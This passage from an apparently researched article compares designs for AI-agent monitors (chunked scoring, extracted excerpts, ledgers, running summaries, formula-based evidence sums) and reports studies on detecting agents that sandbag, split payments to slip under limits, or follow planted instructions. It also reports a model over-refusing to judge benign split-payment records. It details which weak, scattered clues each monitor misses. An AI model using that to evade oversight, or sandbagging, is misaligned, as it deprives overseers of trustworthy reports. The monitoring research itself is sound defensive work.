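| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, the two models have almost the same AUROC, but Sonnet's flags are correct more than three times as often. Even so, if one run in 10,000 were hijacked, only about one in 430 of Sonnet's flags would be correct. Sonnet loses its advantage on AgentDrift, where 27% of the innocent runs are "hard negatives", which detectors more easily mistake for attacks. One of the simpler detectors in the study flagged 12% of ordinary innocent runs and 39% of the hard ones. A false positive rate measured on routine runs can therefore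 greatly understate the rate at a company whose agents often do unusual but innocent things.

Long transcripts can also cause false alarms. In their bank-transfer tests, Yang and colleagues found that standard monitors gave innocent runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones on transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens. Raising the threshold cannot fix this, because the monitor would stop flagging harmful runs before innocent ones.

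A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one with the same error rates read the 20,088 flagged runs from the earlier example. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would flag 81 harmful runs and about 400 innocent ones, so roughly one in six of its flags would be correct. But an innocent run that looks suspicious to one monitor will probably look suspicious to another.

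Strict thresholds are most likely to miss wrongdoing that leaves only weak clues. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a run needs about 40 decibans of evidence before wrongdoing is as likely as not. A command that sends a customer database to a stranger could supply all 40 in one step. The ten oddities and 490 quiet steps in the payments run together supply only 8.5 decibans.

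## Monitors that split, extract or tally the record

A monitor that reads a whole transcript in one call has to find, weigh and combine the clues before it answers. Operators can divide this work among several calls or give part of it to an ordinary program. Every such design discards some of the record, and later steps cannot recover any weak clues in the discarded part.

### Reading in chunks

The simplest approach is to cut the record into chunks. A monitor scores each chunk separately, and a program combines the scores, usually by keeping the highest.

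An experiment from August 2026 compared this method with reading the whole transcript. It used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a dataset of agent runs from the AI evaluation organization METR. In 260 of them the agent sandbagged, or deliberately performed below its ability. Usually a prompt had told it to do so, and the experimenters removed that prompt before the monitor read the transcript. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. It rated every transcript from 0 to 100, both as a whole and in chunks of 20 messages, with a threshold of 50 for a flag.

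| What the agent did | What reading in chunks added |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | Caught about 93% of the cases that the whole-transcript monitor missed |
| Imitated a weaker model | Caught about 86% of them |
| Refused the task | Caught about 45% of them |
| Sabotaged the task | Little |
| Reasoned about irrelevant aspects of the task (53 cases) | Nothing, since both monitors missed every case |
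| Gave up early (17 cases) | Nothing, since both monitors missed every case |

The chunked monitor lost only one case that the whole-transcript monitor had caught, and it raised no false alarms.

GPT-4.1 mini can find a planted fact anywhere in a million tokens, so it was surprising that splitting such short records into chunks helped at all. Perhaps the signs of sandbagging were close together, so the chunks that contained them had little else in them. Nobody measured this, and the experiment tried only one chunk size and one monitor. In the 70 cases that both monitors missed, both gave scores near zero. Splitting a record doesn't help when the model fails to recognize the behavior as suspicious.

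### Why the highest score cannot add up clues

When a program keeps only the highest score, it ignores every clue outside the worst chunk. Suppose an operator splits the 500 payments steps into 25 chunks of 20, and the monitor counts the odd steps in each chunk perfectly. At the rates assumed earlier, flagging every run that has at least two odd steps in any one chunk would catch 79% of dishonest runs and wrongly flag 35% of honest ones. The earlier rule, which flags any run with at least eight odd steps in total, catches 78% of dishonest runs but wrongly flags only 13% of honest ones.

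A monitor that only records whether any chunk contains an odd step does even worse, because 99.3% of honest runs contain at least one. It would give the same score to a run with one mildly odd chunk and a run with ten.

Adding the chunk scores solves this problem, but it doesn't help with facts that are meaningful only together. The same-day payment looks normal in a chunk that doesn't mention the usual thirty-day wait. Overlapping chunks help only when the related steps are close together. An operator could instead give every monitor call a short sheet of background facts, such as the approval limits and the usual payment terms. The monitor could then recognize that the same-day payment is unusual without the rest of the record, but only if someone had thought to include the payment terms.

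### Selecting excerpts for a second model

An extracting monitor uses two models. The first reads the record and copies the passages that might matter. The second reads only those excerpts and gives a suspicion score. Because its input is short, the second model can easily compare a clue from step 61 with one from step 240.

Newer models do seem to benefit from a better-organized record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) arranged the record around the agent's behaviors and the evidence for each, then tested monitors including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The monitors generally did better than with the baseline, but the gains varied by monitor and task and still left much room for improvement. Sometimes a monitor got better at finding the evidence for a decision but worse at interpreting the decision. An operator who checks only whether the right passages reach the second model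 could therefore overestimate how well the whole system works.

The first model will leave out clues that look routine. Leaving out everything that really is routine can also mislead the second model. If the second model sees only ten oddities, it cannot tell whether they came from 100 steps or 5,000, so it canntake the routine steps into account. The first model should therefore report how many steps it read as well as what it found. It should also copy out evidence of innocence, such as the head of finance's request to pay the new supplier at once.

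### Ledgers written by a model

A ledger is a structured list of facts from the record, such as who received each payment and how much. Yang and colleagues tested ledgers on the bank-transfer records described earlier, using seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families. One call reads the whole record and fills in the ledger. A second call reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote a different ledger prompt for each of their four kinds of violation:

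| Violation | Example | What the ledger contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The agent pays an email address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave | The task, the address and a verdict |
| Wrong person for a role | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, who is Jake according to a file, and the agent pays Olivia | The role, the right person, the actual recipient and a verdict |
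| Forbidden total made of permitted parts | The agent sends three payments of $3,100 instead of a forbidden $9,500 | The category, the number of payments and a list of amounts |
| Broken restriction | The user allows payments only for a resort, and the agent uses the dining budget | The restriction, the action and a verdict |

The records came in six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, with 20 for each combination of length group and violation position. The main measure was the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the records with a violation minus the average score of their counterparts without one.

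A baseline monitor read the whole transcript with a general prompt about concerning behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the baseline's gap fell to about zero on transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. With a ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the violations. In these long transcripts, the ledger improved detection of broken restrictions for all seven models, though the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations.

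Ledgers also avoided refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80% to 100% of the split-payment records, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. It did not refuse when the prompt described the same work as neutral log parsing.

The ledger may not account for all of this large improvement. Each ledger prompt specified what to check, while the baseline prompt had only a general description of suspicious behavior. In Xu's test with leaked customer details, a specific question alone greatly improved monitors. Three of the four ledgers also contained a verdict of "pass" or "fail", so the second call mostly had to turn that verdict into a number. The baseline prompt also defined actions without explicit authorization as not suspicious, even though the monitor had to catch unauthorized payments. A fairer baseline would give the monitor the whole transcript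 and the same four questions.

The scoring rules could also have helped, because the second call had to give the maximum score whenever the ledger contained a refusal. A refusal on a guilty record would therefore count as a successful detection. This probably had little effect, since the neutral prompts prevented refusals.

Another objection is that the researchers lengthened the records by adding harmless text. In the wrong-recipient records, added text made up 10% of the tokens in the group just below 30,000 tokens and 47% in the group just above. The baseline's decline could therefore come from the added text, the length or both. The split-payment records have less of this problem, because added text made up only 6% of the longest ones. The baseline did poorly at every length on two of the violations, the wrong person and the broken restriction, so length cannot be the main reason it failed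 on them.

The split-payment case is the most relevant to weak clues, and it also shows a problem with the ledger's neutral language. The ledger lists three payments of $3,100 but doesn't have to include their total or the limit they were meant to avoid. The second call receives only this list, and three similar payments are normal in a task about repaying friends. Yang and colleagues found that the second call sometimes missed the significance of such neutral entries and gave lower scores. A program could easily add the amounts and put the total next to the limit.

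The first call still has to read the whole record, so it can miss things for the same reasons as any other reader. For a 500,000-token record, ten times the minimum length in the longest group, an operator would probably need to fill in the ledger one chunk at a time.

### Ledgers kept by a program

If the relevant facts are already in structured logs, a program can keep track of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and may send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then several steps later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

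The program records which sources went into each file, and a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. Before a sensitive action, the program compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", which means the record is incomplete.

The researchers tested the program on 120 violations and 120 innocent cases. It caught 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in a single action. The table shows how it did on the 80 that were visible only across multiple steps, and how the results changed when the researchers removed parts of the program.

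| Version of the ledger | Violations caught, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ledger | 69 | 5 |
| Without the links between files | 48 | 6 |
| Without any accumulated history | 16 | 3 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 |
| With some events missing from the logs | 51 | 8 |

Each check took about 24 milliseconds and needed no call to a language model. However, the cases were scripted variants of only 24 templates, and the agents in a related test were small models limited to 15 actions.

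A language model can keep a similar ledger when the logs need interpretation. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that works out the current state of an office task before it judges the agent's last action. The state covers a fixed list of items, including approvals, destinations and data sensitivity. On 100 violations that depend on earlier steps, GPT-4o-mini caught 96% this way but only 9% from the last action alone. It also cleared 94% of innocent cases that ended with exactly the same action.

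Access to the earlier steps could explain most of that gap, but Cong and colleagues also tested a rule-based monitor that read those steps without working out the state, and it left 92% of the violations unresolved. GuardAgent, a stronger monitor that reasons about the trajectory, left 39%. These results support writing down the state explicitly, but the test favors the researchers' method because they kept a case in the benchmark only if the violation was detectable from the state.

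In both studies, the violation is certain once the facts are compared. The auditor was allowed to receive only totals but would have received raw rows. In the payments case, the supplier's missing website doesn't establish a violation, because no rule requires suppliers to have one. A ledger can preserve that fact until step 488, but a separate method is needed to determine how much weight to give it.

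### Running summaries

A monitor that cannot fit a record into its context window can keep a running summary. It reads the first fifty steps, writes a summary, reads the next fifty along with the summary, and writes a new one. At the end it judges the agent from the final summary.

Like an agent that compacts its history, the monitor has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter, so it may drop a clue that looks harmless at the time, such as the missing website.

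Rewriting also puts early clues at a disadvantage. Suppose each rewrite keeps a minor detail 90% of the time. With ten pieces of fifty steps, a clue in the first summary goes through nine rewrites and has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of reaching the final one. A clue from the last piece goes through none of these rewrites. The design therefore produces a recency effect even if the model has no position bias. It would help to add a ledger, which is a separate list of small facts and their step numbers that the monitor isn't allowed to shorten.

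A monitor can also summarize each part separately and then summarize the summaries, so that early and late clues go through the same number of steps. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic does this to detect misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model reduces each interaction, which can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. In a second call, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing individual interactions so that a person can check them.

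This can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference may be visible only over many requests. The system can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, which a ledger with fixed columns would have trouble doing. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically cover.

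Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% as mostly or fully accurate and 98% as mostly or fully complete. These ratings suggest that the summaries keep important content, but they are little evidence about weak clues, because a rater can reasonably call a summary complete when it omits a detail that looks harmless. In the click-farm example, the click is the main event of each interaction, so any reasonable summary will mention it. The payments oddities are side details in one long run, so a summary could omit them. A summary that cut that run from 500,000 tokens to 500 would have an average of one token per step.

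*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tried summaries along with other monitoring methods, but even with these methods, agents that operate computers remained much harder to monitor than chatbots. An operator who uses summaries also has to watch for the double counting described earlier.

### Letting a formula do the adding

The designs so far either leave the overall judgment to a model or use a simple rule, such as taking the highest score. Another option is for the model to interpret each clue and a formula to combine the results. The formula applies the same method throughout a run and from one run to the next, and the operator can check how much each clue contributed.

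*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes such a design for business records. A model reads one document at a time, with limited background from earlier ones, and returns its conclusion, a reliability category, its reasons and the location of the evidence. A formula then adds the weights of evidence. If documents share an origin, it reduces the total by the same factor as the earlier formula for correlated clues.

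Wu also shows why the formula has to count documents that lead to no report. Suppose a reader reports a problem in 90% of documents when the problem exists and in 20% when it doesn't, and that the starting probability is 20%. If two out of three documents lead to a report, the probability of the problem is 39%. If two out of six do, it is 0.1%. A rule that raises an alarm after two reports treats these cases alike, so it becomes less strict as the record gets longer. Documents without a report are evidence against the problem, like the quiet steps in the payments run, but only if the reader checked them. A document that a search program never retrieved should have no weight.

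The experiment behind this proposal covered only 33 cases, too few to settle much. Reading documents separately raised precision, the share of reported conclusions that were right, from 65% to 82%, but lowered recall, the share of true conclusions that the system found, from 61% to 46%. On a score that combines precision and recall, a version that gave the most common answer whenever it found nothing tied with reading everything at once. All versions used the same hand-set weights, so the experiment did not test the recommended formula. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labor to forecasting.

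*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) ran a more direct test, with disappointing results. It used 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of which ended in a finding that a country had violated someone's rights. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored every paragraph of the facts by how strongly it pointed to a violation, and also gave a probability for the whole case. The table compares that probability with a combination of formulas that included Bayes' theorem. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often violations occurred.

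| Method | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | Calibration error, Opus 4.8 | Calibration error, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the whole case | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Formulas combine the paragraph scores | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |

The formulas did not improve the rankings, and they made the probabilities much less well calibrated. A plain average of the same paragraph scores had calibration errors of only 0.160 and 0.125, so the paragraph scores did not cause the poor calibration.

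In one case where the court found a violation, Opus gave the case's nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, all of which lean toward a violation. The formula used a base rate of 89.8%, the share of violations in the training cases, so it counted every paragraph with a score below 0.898 as evidence against a violation. It gave a probability of 12%, compared with 79% for the average and 70% for Opus's own judgment of the whole case. With a base rate of 50%, the same nine scores would have given more than 99.999%.

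An answer that swings this far is not a useful measure of the weight of evidence. The model rated how incriminating each paragraph sounded, but Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood ratio. The formula also treated the paragraphs as independent, although they were parts of one connected story. A monitor that used suspicion scores as likelihood ratios would make both mistakes, with far worse effects over 500 steps. The operator would have to learn the weights from labeled runs or at least fit a correction to the final score.

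Averaging paragraph scores can work better than taking the highest one. In a larger test by Saka with 1,000 cases, a simple model based on word frequencies scored the paragraphs. Averaging its scores gave an AUROC of 0.834, while taking the highest gave 0.755, evidently because the useful evidence was spread over several paragraphs.

A live monitor can keep a running total of step scores instead of an average. The monitor in *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) subtracts the median score of an innocent step from each step's score and adds the result to the total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. Corll tested it on agents that might be following harmful instructions planted in the material they read. When the signs were concentrated in a few steps, the peak of the running total had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.828 for the highest single score, a difference that could easily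 be chance.

When the signs were weak and spread out, the result depended on the detector that scored the steps. For one kind of action, the detector scored the weak signs slightly higher than ordinary steps. Adding these signs to a run raised the running total more than adding harmless text did. The total distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.417 for the highest single score. For other kinds of action, the detector scored the weak signs and ordinary steps about the same, and the running total was useless. Each comparison involved only a handful of runs, but it follows from the arithmetic that adding scores can only strengthen a difference already present in them.

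The floor at zero also makes scattered clues harder to accumulate. Suppose an odd step scores 0.05 above the baseline and a typical quiet step scores 0.01 below it. Five quiet steps then erase the clue, and the payments oddities are about fifty steps apart. This kind of total therefore works better for clues that come close together. A total without a floor would keep the old clues, but it would also keep every deduction for the quiet steps, as Wald's test does until it reaches a threshold.

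### Choosing a design

The table shows which clues each design suits. An operator can also combine designs, for example by using both the highest chunk score and a sum.

| Design | Clue pattern it suits | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in one call | A few related clues in a fairly short record | Clues in the middle of a long record |
| Chunks, highest score kept | One blatant act, or several clues within a few messages | Weak clues in different chunks |
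| Chunks, scores added | Many weak clues that are recognizable one at a time | Facts that matter only in combination |
| Excerpts for a second model | A few relevant passages in a lot of unrelated text | Clues that look routine, and the number of ordinary steps |
| Ledger written by a model | A known kind of violation spread over several steps | Anything the ledger has no entry for |
| Ledger kept by a program | Amounts, files and approvals that together break a stated rule | Clues that need interpretation or are missing from the logs |
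| Running summary | A theme that recurs throughout the record | Early details that looked harmless at the time |
| Summaries of summaries | The same activity repeated over many sessions | Side details within a session |
| Model interprets, formula adds | Many nearly independent clues whose weights the operator can estimate from past runs | Combinations of clues, and accuracy when the weights are wrong |
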